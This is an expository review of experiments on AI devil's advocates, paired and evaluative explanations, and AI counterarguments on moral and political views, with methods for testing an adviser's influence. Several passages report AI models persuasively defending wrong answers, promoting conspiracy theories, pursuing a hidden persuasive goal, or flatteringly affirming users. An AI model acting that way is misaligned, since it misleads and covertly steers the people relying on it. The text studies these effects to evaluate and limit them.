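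When a group has an AI's recommendation, a devil's advocate can argue against either the recommendation or the group's majority view. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested both approaches in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), using GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old.

The experiment had 350 participants in 120 groups, most with three members. They read profiles of real criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each participant made a prediction, saw one from an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case with the group and then made a final prediction. The researchers had trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier crimes, so its predictions for them were especially unreliable. In the experiment, it was right on 37.5% of these defendants' profiles and 62.5% of the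 others.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. In others it posted three short criticisms at the start, or took part throughout. The interactive version worked in three steps:

1. The model checked whether a new message contained an analysis of the case.
2. If so, the model checked whether the message agreed with the position it was supposed to challenge.
3. If it did, the model replied with one or two sentences questioning the reasoning.

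Only the interactive devil's advocate that challenged RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The improvement was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect in either version.

This is weak evidence. The *p*-value was 0.047, and with four designs tested against the same comparison groups, one result this close to the usual threshold could easily be luck. No design significantly reduced reliance on RiskComp when it was wrong. The gain came mainly from the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the devil's advocate might have helped more with other defendants if it had been given information about what was missing from the training data. It sometimes raised the right question. In one group it asked whether RiskComp was biased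 against Black defendants, but it had no information with which to answer.

RiskComp's poor record also made objecting to it unusually worthwhile. It was right about 56% of the time across the mix of cases in the experiment, so a system that always took the other side would have been right about 44% of the time. Against an adviser that is right 95% of the time, such a system would argue for the wrong answer in 19 cases out of 20.

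People in the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, and they thought less of the information their teammates gave them. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument was uncomfortable even though it helped. Some participants stopped listening when the devil's advocate repeated itself, and one wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". A developer who chose a design based on users' ratings of their own performance would probably have rejected the one that worked best.

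### Groups of unequal power

A language model could be useful where people are afraid to disagree, because it has no career to lose. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* with 48 people in South Korea, in 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions nudged seniors towards the safe option and juniors towards a bold one, and seniors decided whether the junior deserved a bonus. In one of the two tasks, GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument about every eight messages.

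The counterarguments raised satisfaction with the decision from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the process from 5.10 to 5.55. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished, did not change significantly.

In the follow-up, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), the junior in half of the 24 groups could also send the AI a private message. The AI rephrased the message and posted it as its own opinion, mixed in with counterarguments it had generated. Seniors didn't know about this feature, so they couldn't tell that anyone in the group disagreed. The table shows how the juniors rated the experience on a scale from 1 to 7.

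| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The private channel was meant to protect juniors, but it made them feel less safe and more marginalised. Interviews suggest this was because seniors found the AI easy to dismiss ("It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it"). Juniors lost nothing when seniors ignored a counterargument the AI had generated itself, but when the AI passed on a junior's idea, the junior had to watch it be ignored without being able to defend it openly. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on.

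Each AI condition had only 12 juniors, and their ratings varied widely. The groups that saw only the AI's own counterarguments also appear to be the 12 groups from the 2025 paper, because the juniors' psychological safety has the same average and spread in both. The rise in satisfaction is therefore probably a single finding that both papers report.

These experiments measured experience and participation but couldn't measure accuracy, because neither task had a right answer. Groups in the 2026 experiment sided with the seniors about 80% of the time. A junior who feels better about a discussion may speak up more in the next one, which could eventually improve decisions. But Chiang's groups were most accurate when they felt they had done worst, so satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

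### Explaining why a claim is true and why it is false

An AI can also argue for both answers itself. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this by splitting 80 people into five groups of 16 and asking each person to judge whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players write statements to fool one another, and checking one took at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), both of these, or two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

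ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right answer for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right when that explanation was right and when it was wrong. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how often people agreed with ChatGPT's answer when it was right minus how often they agreed when it was wrong, in percentage points.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Difference in agreement |
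|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 |
| Paired explanations | 73% | 56% | 29 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 33 |
| Passages and single explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. Paired explanations prevented this, raising accuracy from 35% to 56%. But they also lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% when the single explanation would have been right. Some of the improvement therefore came from people relying less on ChatGPT, though the last column suggests they also became somewhat better at telling good answers from bad ones.

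The passages did at least as well as the paired explanations, although the groups were too small to rank the two. People took longer with the passages, about two and a half minutes a claim compared with one minute for a single explanation. Adding the explanation to the passages saved no time, and when ChatGPT was wrong, the explanation seemed to lead people back towards its mistake.

### Fluent arguments for wrong answers

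The weakness of paired explanations is that the model can argue well for the false side. One false claim in Si's study was that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers, with 2,326 wins, when he ranks fifth. ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true repeated that he ranks third, citing "the evidence from Wikipedia", while its explanation of why the claim was false gave the correct rank. A reader who doesn't follow baseball couldn't tell which of the two confident explanations was right.

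People most often chose by comparing how strong the two explanations seemed, which accounted for 41.8% of the reasons they gave. One person thought the supporting side was "trying too hard". In another 26.9%, the two explanations agreed because ChatGPT couldn't or wouldn't argue for the false side. For example, its argument against the claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons was that Neptune has 14.

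The paired explanations therefore worked partly because the model argued unconvincingly for false answers. A model that argued better would give away the right answer less often. Newer models also make fewer mistakes of this kind, so readers may need an opposing explanation less often, but when these models do argue for a false answer, readers will have fewer clues that it is false.

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, asked models to defend wrong answers to 500 commonsense questions. They told the models to argue strongly and not to admit that any other answer was possible, much as a developer might instruct a devil's advocate. People rated how convincing each wrong answer was on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4's explanations raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53, and people rated the explanations 4.85 for fluency and 4.68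 for factual correctness.

The researchers had deliberately picked wrong answers that were nearly as good as the right ones. For example, one question asks what governments sometimes have too much of, and "trouble" counts as wrong. Explanations by two other models had much smaller effects, so these results don't show that a model can make any falsehood convincing. Another model searched the explanations for persuasive techniques. It found selective evidence in 79% of GPT-4's explanations and claims about the answer's advantages over the other options in 90%. These are forms of emphasis framing and omission, so an AI that objects to an adviser's framing can easily add its own slant.

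Letting both sides argue for longer may help a little. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people who started misinformed were right 33.3% of the time before a debate, 39.6% after it and 41.7% after discussing it with another judge. Their confidence rose more, from 60.5% to 73.2%, so they ended up surer of answers that were still mostly wrong. People who started well informed improved from 64.9% to 70.2%, almost the same as the 70.1% that human judges achieved after AI debates about controversial factual claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025).

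The debate helped weaker AI judges, but the benefit disappeared when they discussed the debate. A developer who wants a model to decide which side won therefore needs to test that model as well.

### Evidence for and against every option

Evaluative AI goes beyond arguing for more than one answer by giving evidence for and against each option without recommending one. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed it as an alternative to systems that recommend an option and then justify it. The hope is that having to compare the options will keep people from accepting or dismissing an AI's recommendation without thinking. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* that only a handful of working versions exist.

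The best test so far is about reporting illegal posts on social media, an option that European law requires platforms to offer. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, built a mock social network and analysed how 450 people in Germany used it. Each person went through 12 posts, two of which broke German law, and had to choose which law each of those two broke. The cases involved banned symbols, incitement, hate speech and drug sales.

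A third of the participants had no AI. Another third had a conventional assistant, which highlighted one law and explained why it applied. The rest had an evaluative assistant, which gave arguments for and against the candidate laws without highlighting any of them. Both assistants were right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When the evaluative assistant was wrong, it gave stronger supporting arguments for the wrong law and played down the others.

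| | Conventional assistant | Evaluative assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The evaluative assistant greatly reduced the harm from the AI's mistakes. It helped most when the wrong law was similar enough to the right one to be plausible, such as incitement in place of hate speech. It helped less when the law was irrelevant, because people usually noticed the mistake with the conventional assistant too.

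The 4.7-point loss when the AI was right was not statistically significant, but the researchers couldn't show that the two assistants were equally good. Some of the benefit may have come from removing the highlight rather than from the arguments. Testing an assistant that listed the candidate laws with one argument each and highlighted none would help separate the two effects.

Choosing the right law didn't mean users understood the case better. They also had to explain in writing why the post was illegal, and two trained raters found these explanations no better with the evaluative assistant than with the conventional one or with no AI. The evaluative assistant didn't make people more restrained either. When the AI suggested an overly broad law, 91.7% of people with the evaluative assistant chose a severe action such as removing the post, compared with 81.5% of the others, though this difference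 could be due to chance.

Yin and colleagues want evaluative AI to rank the options by the strength of the evidence. In their medical example, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a drug that opens the airways scores 0.31. They don't regard the ranking as a decision, and they want users to be able to challenge the weight of any piece of evidence. But a user in a hurry may well treat the top option as a recommendation, bringing back the problem that evaluative AI is supposed to solve. And if more supporting evidence moves an option up, a system might manipulate the ranking by splitting one reason for an option into two, much as splitting a branch of the fault tree made that cause seem more important.

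### When an objection is worth making

Whether showing both sides improves accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose it is right in a share *p* of cases. Let *G* be the number of points that people gain from seeing both sides when the AI is wrong, and *L* the number they lose when it is right. Showing both sides raises average accuracy if the gains outweigh the losses:

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

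In Si's experiment, paired explanations raised accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 when it was right, so they improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time. At that rate, paired explanations lower overall accuracy by about 6 points, even though they kept many people from being misled by bad explanations.

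In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, the gain was 28 points and the loss 4.7, so the two kinds of assistant would break even if the AI were right about 86% of the time. The assistants in the experiment were designed to be right only half the time, so the evaluative one did much better. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same figures would put the conventional assistant ahead by about 3 points. This is only a rough guide, because the true loss could plausibly be anything from zero to about 13 points, which would put the break-even point anywhere from 100% to 68%.

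The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong diagnosis does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, a devil's advocate is worth having even against a very accurate adviser. People might also become less careful as an adviser gets better, and then they would gain more from an objection on the rare occasions when the adviser was wrong.

The other important factor is probably whether readers can check the arguments. Sekwenz's participants had the post in front of them and could compare it with what each side wrote about the law. Si's participants could not check whether Joe Torre ranked third or fifth unless they were in a group that saw the passages. This would explain why showing both sides reduced accuracy so much less in the newer experiment, though the tasks and models also differed in other ways.

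Si and colleagues suggest showing an explanation when the model is probably right and the raw passages when it is probably wrong. That would avoid most of the harm from objecting to good advice, but it requires a reliable estimate of when the model is wrong. A simpler rule is for the devil's advocate to supply evidence with every objection. An official who is told only that the site may sit on clay has to judge the objection by how well it reads. A geologist could check it if the devil's advocate added that the old survey found clay at 12 metres in two of its nine boreholes and attached the drilling records.

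## Machine counterarguments on moral and political questions

An official choosing a waste site can have a geologist check whether it sits on clay, but can't check in the same way whether a government owes more to its present citizens than to people living 200 years from now. If an AI's counterargument changes the official's mind about that obligation, the official may have thought harder, or the AI may simply have steered them.

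In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined about 68,000 public prompts and found that people's use of language models as authorities on subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job, grew between 2023 and 2026. Another 52 people, who donated their chat histories, were often unaware that they used AI this way, and unhappy about it when they saw the analysis.

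### Whose view does the counterargument attack?

Suppose the adviser recommends sealing the waste site. If it then gives the official the best case for the clinics, it is challenging its own recommendation, which may reduce its influence. But if the official says they prefer the clinics and the adviser argues against that view, it is giving more advice to seal the site, even though this can look like the same healthy challenge.

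Arguing against the official's view and arguing against the adviser's own recommendation can move the net shift in opposite directions. Suppose 50% of officials would seal the site without advice and 70% would after hearing the adviser recommend it, a net shift of 20 points. If the adviser then argues with the 30% who disagree and a third of them change their minds, the share rises to 80% and the net shift to 30 points. If the adviser instead argues against its own recommendation and a seventh of the 70% change their minds, the share falls to 60% and the net shift to 10 points.

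When the official already agrees with the recommendation to seal, an objection to sealing challenges both the adviser and the official. The objection can undo some of the adviser's influence if the advice produced the agreement, but it moves the official away from their original view if they favoured sealing all along. An adviser can tell which happened only if it asked for the official's view before giving its own.

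### Changing people's minds about trolleys

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested objections to the user's view on two moral dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a switch that diverts it towards one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both actions sacrifice one life to save five, but most people find pushing the man much worse. Of the 130 participants in Japan, 64.6% thought it appropriate to pull the switch and 26.9% to push the man.

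Participants rated each action on a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate". The experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against it. Participants read the argument aloud and rated the action again. GPT-4o had written the arguments in late 2024, and each covered five perspectives and avoided emotional appeals. In the second rating, 32.31% of participants moved to the other side of the scale in the switch dilemma, and 36.92% did in the footbridge dilemma.

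These numbers are hard to interpret because nobody answered twice without reading a counterargument. Someone who moved from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a reversal, and some people near the middle might have crossed over anyway. Participants may also have felt some pressure to change their answers in front of an experimenter who had just presented an objection. Nobody read a counterargument written by a human either, so the experiment can't show whether the AI mattered or any well-organised argument would have had the same effect.

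The researchers also compared 56 adults aged 19 to 28 with 74 aged 65 to 83.

| Reversed their judgement | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23.2% | 39.2% |
| Footbridge | 32.1% | 40.5% |

The overall age difference in reversals was not statistically significant (*p* = .08), although older adults moved significantly further along the scale in the switch dilemma. Older adults who reversed in the footbridge dilemma scored lower on most of the cognitive tests. But 84% of the younger group had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older group, so unfamiliarity with the technology may explain part of the difference.

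General trust in AI did not predict who reversed their judgement. People were more likely to reverse if they had found the judgement difficult and, in the switch dilemma, if they had been less confident in it. Such people are probably also the most likely to ask for advice.

An AI that argues against whatever each user thinks also pushes a population towards an even split. Suppose that a share *p* of people approve of an action, and that a share *r* of the people on each side reverse. The new share *p*′ is then:

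$$p' = p(1-r) + (1-p)r \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2r)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With the reversal rates that Tamura and colleagues found, approval would fall from 65% to 55% for the switch and rise from 27% to 44% for the footbridge. The gap between the two would shrink from 38 points to 11, whether or not there is a good moral reason to treat them differently. Approval for the switch would fall by only about 10 points, even though almost a third of people had changed their minds.

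### Watching AI personas debate

An adviser can have several AI characters disagree with one another instead of attacking the user directly. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) built such a system with GPT-4. It created personas with different professions, who took turns arguing about questions such as whether abortion should be legal or whether the United States should introduce a universal basic income. Users could edit, replace or delete the personas.

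Forty students explored four topics with this system and four with a search engine that listed excerpts for and against each proposal side by side. An eye tracker recorded what they looked at. The experiment therefore compared a debate with a balanced list, and didn't test whether a debate works better than nothing.

On average, students spent 52% of their looking time on opposing content with the debate and 54% with the search engine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their beliefs moved slightly away from their starting positions with both systems, with no significant difference between the two, and the median change was zero.

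The way the researchers measured attention probably flatters the debate system. They divided the looking time *T* on each side by the number of personas *N* on that side:

$$\text{attention to opposing views} = \frac{T_{\text{opposing}}/N_{\text{opposing}}}{T_{\text{opposing}}/N_{\text{opposing}} + T_{\text{agreeing}}/N_{\text{agreeing}}}$$

A student who spends 60 seconds on three agreeing personas and 40 seconds on two opposing ones scores 50% because each persona got 20 seconds, even though only 40% of the student's time went to the other side. This difference matters because students chose, on average, about one fewer opposing persona than agreeing ones. The researchers also left out trials where students looked at only one side, which are the clearest cases of avoiding disagreement.

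Shi and colleagues report one encouraging sign, which they call a buffering effect. Students who scored higher on a test of bias towards confirming information looked less at opposing content when they used the search engine, but this pattern almost disappeared with the debate. The difference between the systems was not statistically significant for either looking time (*p* = .085) or the number of glances (*p* = .150). In the researchers' statistical model, students who used the debate gave opposing views about 52% of their attention regardless of their bias, while the least biased students gave those views more than that with the search engine. So the pattern seems to have flattened largely because open-minded students looked less at the other side, which isn't much of a benefit.

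Students who chose a larger share of opposing personas changed their beliefs more. Those students may already have been more open to changing their minds, but the correlation is still a reason not to let users remove every persona who disagrees with them.

### Arguing less with a machine

Believing that an objection comes from a machine can also make people resist it less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model instructed to change their minds wrote every reply, but some participants thought they were talking to a chatbot and others thought they were talking to another participant.

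People who thought they were talking to an AI were more persuaded. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. The same model wrote the replies whether or not people thought they were talking to an AI, so longer or better replies can't explain the difference, though they seem to explain much of AI's success against expert debaters.

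Tomaino explains the result in three steps:

1. People think an AI's position is fixed, either because it can't really hold an opinion or because someone has programmed the opinion in.
2. Arguing with something that can't change its mind seems pointless, so they mostly listen.
3. Arguing would have made them think of reasons for their own view, and without those reasons they are easier to persuade.

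Three further tests fit this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when people were told it could be persuaded, and again when they were given the goal of persuading it. When people read a message they couldn't answer, the AI lost its advantage over a human. The warning about ChatGPT's political bias also fits, since it made people argue back more and reduced persuasion.

A developer could therefore weaken an adviser's influence by telling users, if it is true, that the adviser revises its recommendation when they give it a good reason. The drawback is that when people argue, they mainly defend what they already think, so this protects a careless first impression as much as a patient's considered preference.

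Whether people think they are talking to an AI doesn't always affect how persuasive it is. Dolan's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and other questionable ideas whether they thought it was a machine or a person. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes another, in which people talked to ChatGPT about false or unsupported political beliefs. Researchers introduced it as a human expert, as ChatGPT or as a layperson, and its persuasiveness did not appear to depend on which. Both experiments concerned claims that evidence can contradict. There is less evidence to respond to on matters of taste or principle, so whether people bother to argue may matter more.

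### Why people might still discount an AI that disagrees

In a 2026 University of Michigan study, people discounted AI that disagreed with them, which seems to contradict the previous finding. Both findings could hold if people give a disagreeing AI less weight than an agreeing one but more weight than a person who makes the same objection. The difference might also come from the topics, how much people had at stake, or what the researchers measured.

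Political topics alone don't seem to remove the AI's advantage. *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views* reports four experiments with 2,061 people on potentially polarising issues. Participants were more receptive to messages against their own position when the messages came from an AI, which they saw as less biased and less intent on persuading them than a human.

People with strong opinions can still change their views. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI*, had chatbots argue against the most polarised political views of 1,035 people, and those views became less extreme. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments led by the political scientist Lisa Argyle with nearly 3,700 Americans. Participants either read or discussed AI arguments against their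 views on immigration or schools, or were in a control group. The arguments moved people by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and a six-turn debate did no better than a single generic paragraph.

Having a personal stake in a question may be different from having a strong opinion about it. When people discuss morning exercise or immigration, their own conduct isn't in question. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, Cheng (2025) found that talking to an AI that affirmed what they had done made people less willing to repair the relationship. So agreement can influence people who want to hear that they were right, and they may well discount an AI that tells them they were wrong. But the experiments didn't compare a disagreeing AI with a disagreeing person, so they don't show whether a personal stake reverses Tomaino's result.

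The best-supported explanation is the choice of measure, because people can think poorly of an argument that moves them. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Americans talked to an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI argued for the theory with some people and against it with others. In the first of four experiments, it raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against, which is not a significant difference. Yet people rated the AI that argued against the theory as more adversarial, with weaker arguments (3.84 compared with 4.11 out of 5), and their trust in AI rose less. Costello and colleagues suggest that this was because it challenged an idea that people had found partly credible. A study that measured only ratings would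 have concluded that people discounted the disagreement. (A pooled analysis in the same paper gives the better ratings to the AI that argued against the theories, which is hard to square with these results.)

Different measures of belief can also give different results. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) separates people who switch sides from people who keep their position but become less sure. If researchers count only switches, an objection that leaves most users less certain will look ineffective. Researchers could measure how much each explanation contributes by varying both the AI's position and its label, on trivial and personal questions, and recording ratings as well as beliefs.

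### Correcting an argument afterwards

The conspiracy experiments, with 3,996 participants in total, also show that a counterargument can work after an AI has changed someone's mind. Participants whose AI had argued for a conspiracy theory read afterward that it might have used false or invented information. A new copy of the model, given the whole conversation and the original instructions, then went through the false claims with them and rebutted each one.

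| Change in belief, in points out of 100 | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| After the misleading conversation | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After the correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |

People ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. In the fourth experiment, participants whose AI had argued against the theory also had a corrective conversation, but the effect of the original arguments persisted, so people weren't simply agreeing with whichever AI spoke last.

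This is encouraging for an adviser that puts its objection after its recommendation, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The correction came within minutes and combined rebuttals with an explicit warning that the AI had probably misled people. An adviser that just adds "some people disagree" to its advice provides neither a rebuttal nor a warning. No group got only the warning or only the rebuttals, so the experiments can't separate their effects. The participants had also started out unsure, so they had no long-held belief to give up.

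The correction also relied on rebutting false claims, which slanted moral advice may not contain. In the third experiment, the AI had to argue for the theories using only accurate information. It still raised belief by 4.6 points, though only about 6% of its checkable supporting claims were false. A fact-checker could do little about the other 94%, so a correction for slanted advice has to add the considerations the advice left out. In the waste site case, a second AI could read the advice and add that the official may owe more to present citizens, even though every number in the advice was right.

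Another problem on moral questions is that a correction can overshoot. Ending 5.8 points below the starting belief is good when the theory is false, as about nine in ten of these were. But if a correction about duties to present citizens left the official less willing to seal the site than before they asked for advice, the second AI would have steered the official too, in the opposite direction.

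### Objecting to the adviser's own recommendation

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* provides the closest test of an objection to an adviser's own position. It compared people who heard from a single AI adviser with people who watched two AIs debate claims about COVID-19. It reports that the debate made people's judgements more accurate and their confidence better matched to their accuracy, even when they had strong prior beliefs. The debate also reduced harmful reversals of belief. However, these claims had correct answers, and an opponent has an obvious advantage when the adviser is wrong about a fact.

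The table sets out what the counterarguments attacked in each case.

| Source | Target of the counterargument | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Tamura and colleagues | The user's judgement | Moral |
| Tomaino | The user's opinion | Matters of taste |
| Hruschka and Appel | The user's most polarised views | Political |
| Petrova | The user's policy views | Political |
| Shi and colleagues | Other personas' arguments, on both sides | Mostly political |
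| Costello and colleagues (the correction) | False claims by an earlier AI | Factual |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | The other AI's case | Factual |

The devil's advocate that challenged RiskComp's predictions dealt with a factual question, because researchers knew which defendants had reoffended. None of these experiments gave people a recommendation on a moral or political question and then argued against it. The idea that such an objection reduces the adviser's influence therefore rests on experiments with factual questions and on the older research in which unanswered objections made messages slightly less persuasive.

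Until someone runs that experiment, developers should be careful with features that invite users to state their view first. A user's answer to "Which way are you leaning?" gives the adviser a position to argue against. If the adviser challenges only the users who disagree with it, it will look thoughtful in every conversation while moving users overall towards its own recommendation.

A safer rule is to give everyone the same main objection to the recommendation, whichever option they favor, and to argue against a user's own moral view only when the user asks. The adviser should still correct factual mistakes. If the official prefers the clinics in the belief that the leak is harmless, the adviser should say that it would kill 5,000 people. If the official knows this and still thinks present citizens come first, the adviser can explain what follows from that view without trying to change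 it.

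## Testing whether the intervention reduced influence

To find out whether a counterframe, a steelman or a disclosure weakens an adviser's influence, researchers have to show the adviser's answers to people and compare their choices with those of people who had no advice, because reading the answers won't show how they affect choices.

### A test with five groups

The evaluator picks a decision between options A and B and writes the advice in two opposite framings. People are then randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups get the advice, each with a different combination of framing and intervention or no intervention. The fifth gets no advice. The table gives invented percentages of people choosing A.

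| | Framing that favours A | Framing that favours B | Frame gap | Average | Net shift towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | – | 50% | – |
| Advice alone | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 50% | 0 points |
| Advice with intervention | 62% | 58% | 4 points | 60% | 10 points |

The intervention reduced the frame gap by 87%, but it also moved people 10 points towards A on average. A developer who looked only at the frame gap would miss this shift. Nearly all of the change came from people who read the framing that favours B, whose figure rose from 35% to 58%. The other group's fell only from 65% to 62%. This could happen if the added text made a strong case for A to one group and a weak case for B to the other.

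The no-advice group is the hardest to design, because people can't choose between options they know nothing about. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some discussed a policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. The control group read information cards, which also favoured one side. That comparison shows whether a conversation persuades people more than slanted cards do, but not how much either influenced them compared with no advice. A better design would give the unadvised group whatever people normally have before they consult the adviser, such as a hospital's standard leaflet.

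The groups should also go through the same steps. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. People donated an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. But only the advised groups had to state a preference before the conversation, which could have affected their final answers.

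The advice should come from real conversations if that is how people will use the adviser. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would split the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as human advisers suggested.

### What to measure

The evaluator should record:

- Choices, with something at stake if possible. Akbulut and colleagues asked people whether they would sign a petition or give up part of a bonus.
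- Confidence, because an intervention can leave people's choices alone while making them surer.
- Recall of the other side. People write down the best reason against their choice without looking back at the advice, and raters who don't know which group they were in score the answers.
- Accuracy, if the question has a right answer, with separate figures for when the advice was right and when it was wrong.

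If the intervention doesn't reduce the adviser's influence, testing whether people remember the objection can help explain why. If they can't remember it, they may never have taken it in, and a shorter or more prominent version might work. If they remember it and still follow the advice, they may have found it weak.

Ratings of the adviser should come last, so that questions about fairness don't prompt people to reconsider their choices.

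The evaluator should then repeat the measurements some weeks later, because some effects fade and others don't. If a patient has a month to decide, an intervention that works for only an hour is little use. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts from 1 to 9 and discuss them with chatbots. When a chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later.

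### When people follow the advice and ignore the wording

The pattern in the invented example occurred when Druckman added party labels to the disease problem in an experiment with 464 students. Labelling the certain programme with the student's own party cut the frame gap by 29 points but moved the average about 20 points towards that programme.

An evaluator could easily miss this influence by combining these students with those who saw the opposing party's name on the certain programme. The combined average is 45%, only one point below the figure for neutral labels, because the party labels pushed some students towards the certain programme and others away from it. If an adviser recommends different options to different people, the evaluator should measure how often people choose the option it recommended to them and compare that with how often unadvised people choose the same option.

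Credible advice may do less to offset framings that contain arguments. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports an experiment with 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. Learning Donald Trump's or Joe Biden's position shifted the views of members of his party, often by more than the messages did, but the messages were just as persuasive when they contradicted the leader's position. This is compatible with Druckman's result if credible advice leads people to disregard arbitrary wording but not arguments. An intervention that reduces the effects of equivalency framing therefore needs to be tested separately on emphasis framing.

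### How many people the test needs

Testing whether a frame gap shrank takes many more people than testing whether it exists. Suppose there are *n* people in each of the four groups that get advice. The sampling variance of each group's percentage is at most 0.25/*n*. The cut in the frame gap depends on all four percentages, so their variances add up:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.25}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

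For an 80% chance of detecting a cut at the usual 5% threshold, the true cut has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). The number of people needed in each group is therefore:

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8}{\text{cut}}\right)^2 \qquad \left(\frac{2.8}{0.20}\right)^2 = 196 \qquad \left(\frac{2.8}{0.10}\right)^2 = 784$$

Detecting a 20-point cut takes 196 people in each of the four groups, or 784 in total. Detecting a 10-point cut takes 784 in each group, or 3,136 in total.

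Two groups of 98 people are enough to detect a 20-point frame gap. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, explains that showing that such an effect disappears takes twice as many people per group, and showing that it shrinks by 70% takes four times as many. If the original study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a new study with groups of the same size has only a 51% chance of detecting that the effect has disappeared.

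Many experiments with four groups are smaller because they have a different aim. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested two ways of personalising an AI's investment advice, with 60 people in each group. For a yes-or-no choice, groups of that size could reliably detect a cut in the frame gap only if it were about 36 points or more. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* explains that the sample-size calculation depends on whether a trial aims to evaluate several treatments at once or to find out whether one changes the effect of another. An evaluator who used the calculation for separate treatments would recruit 196 people in total to detect a 20-point effect, a quarter of the number this test needs.

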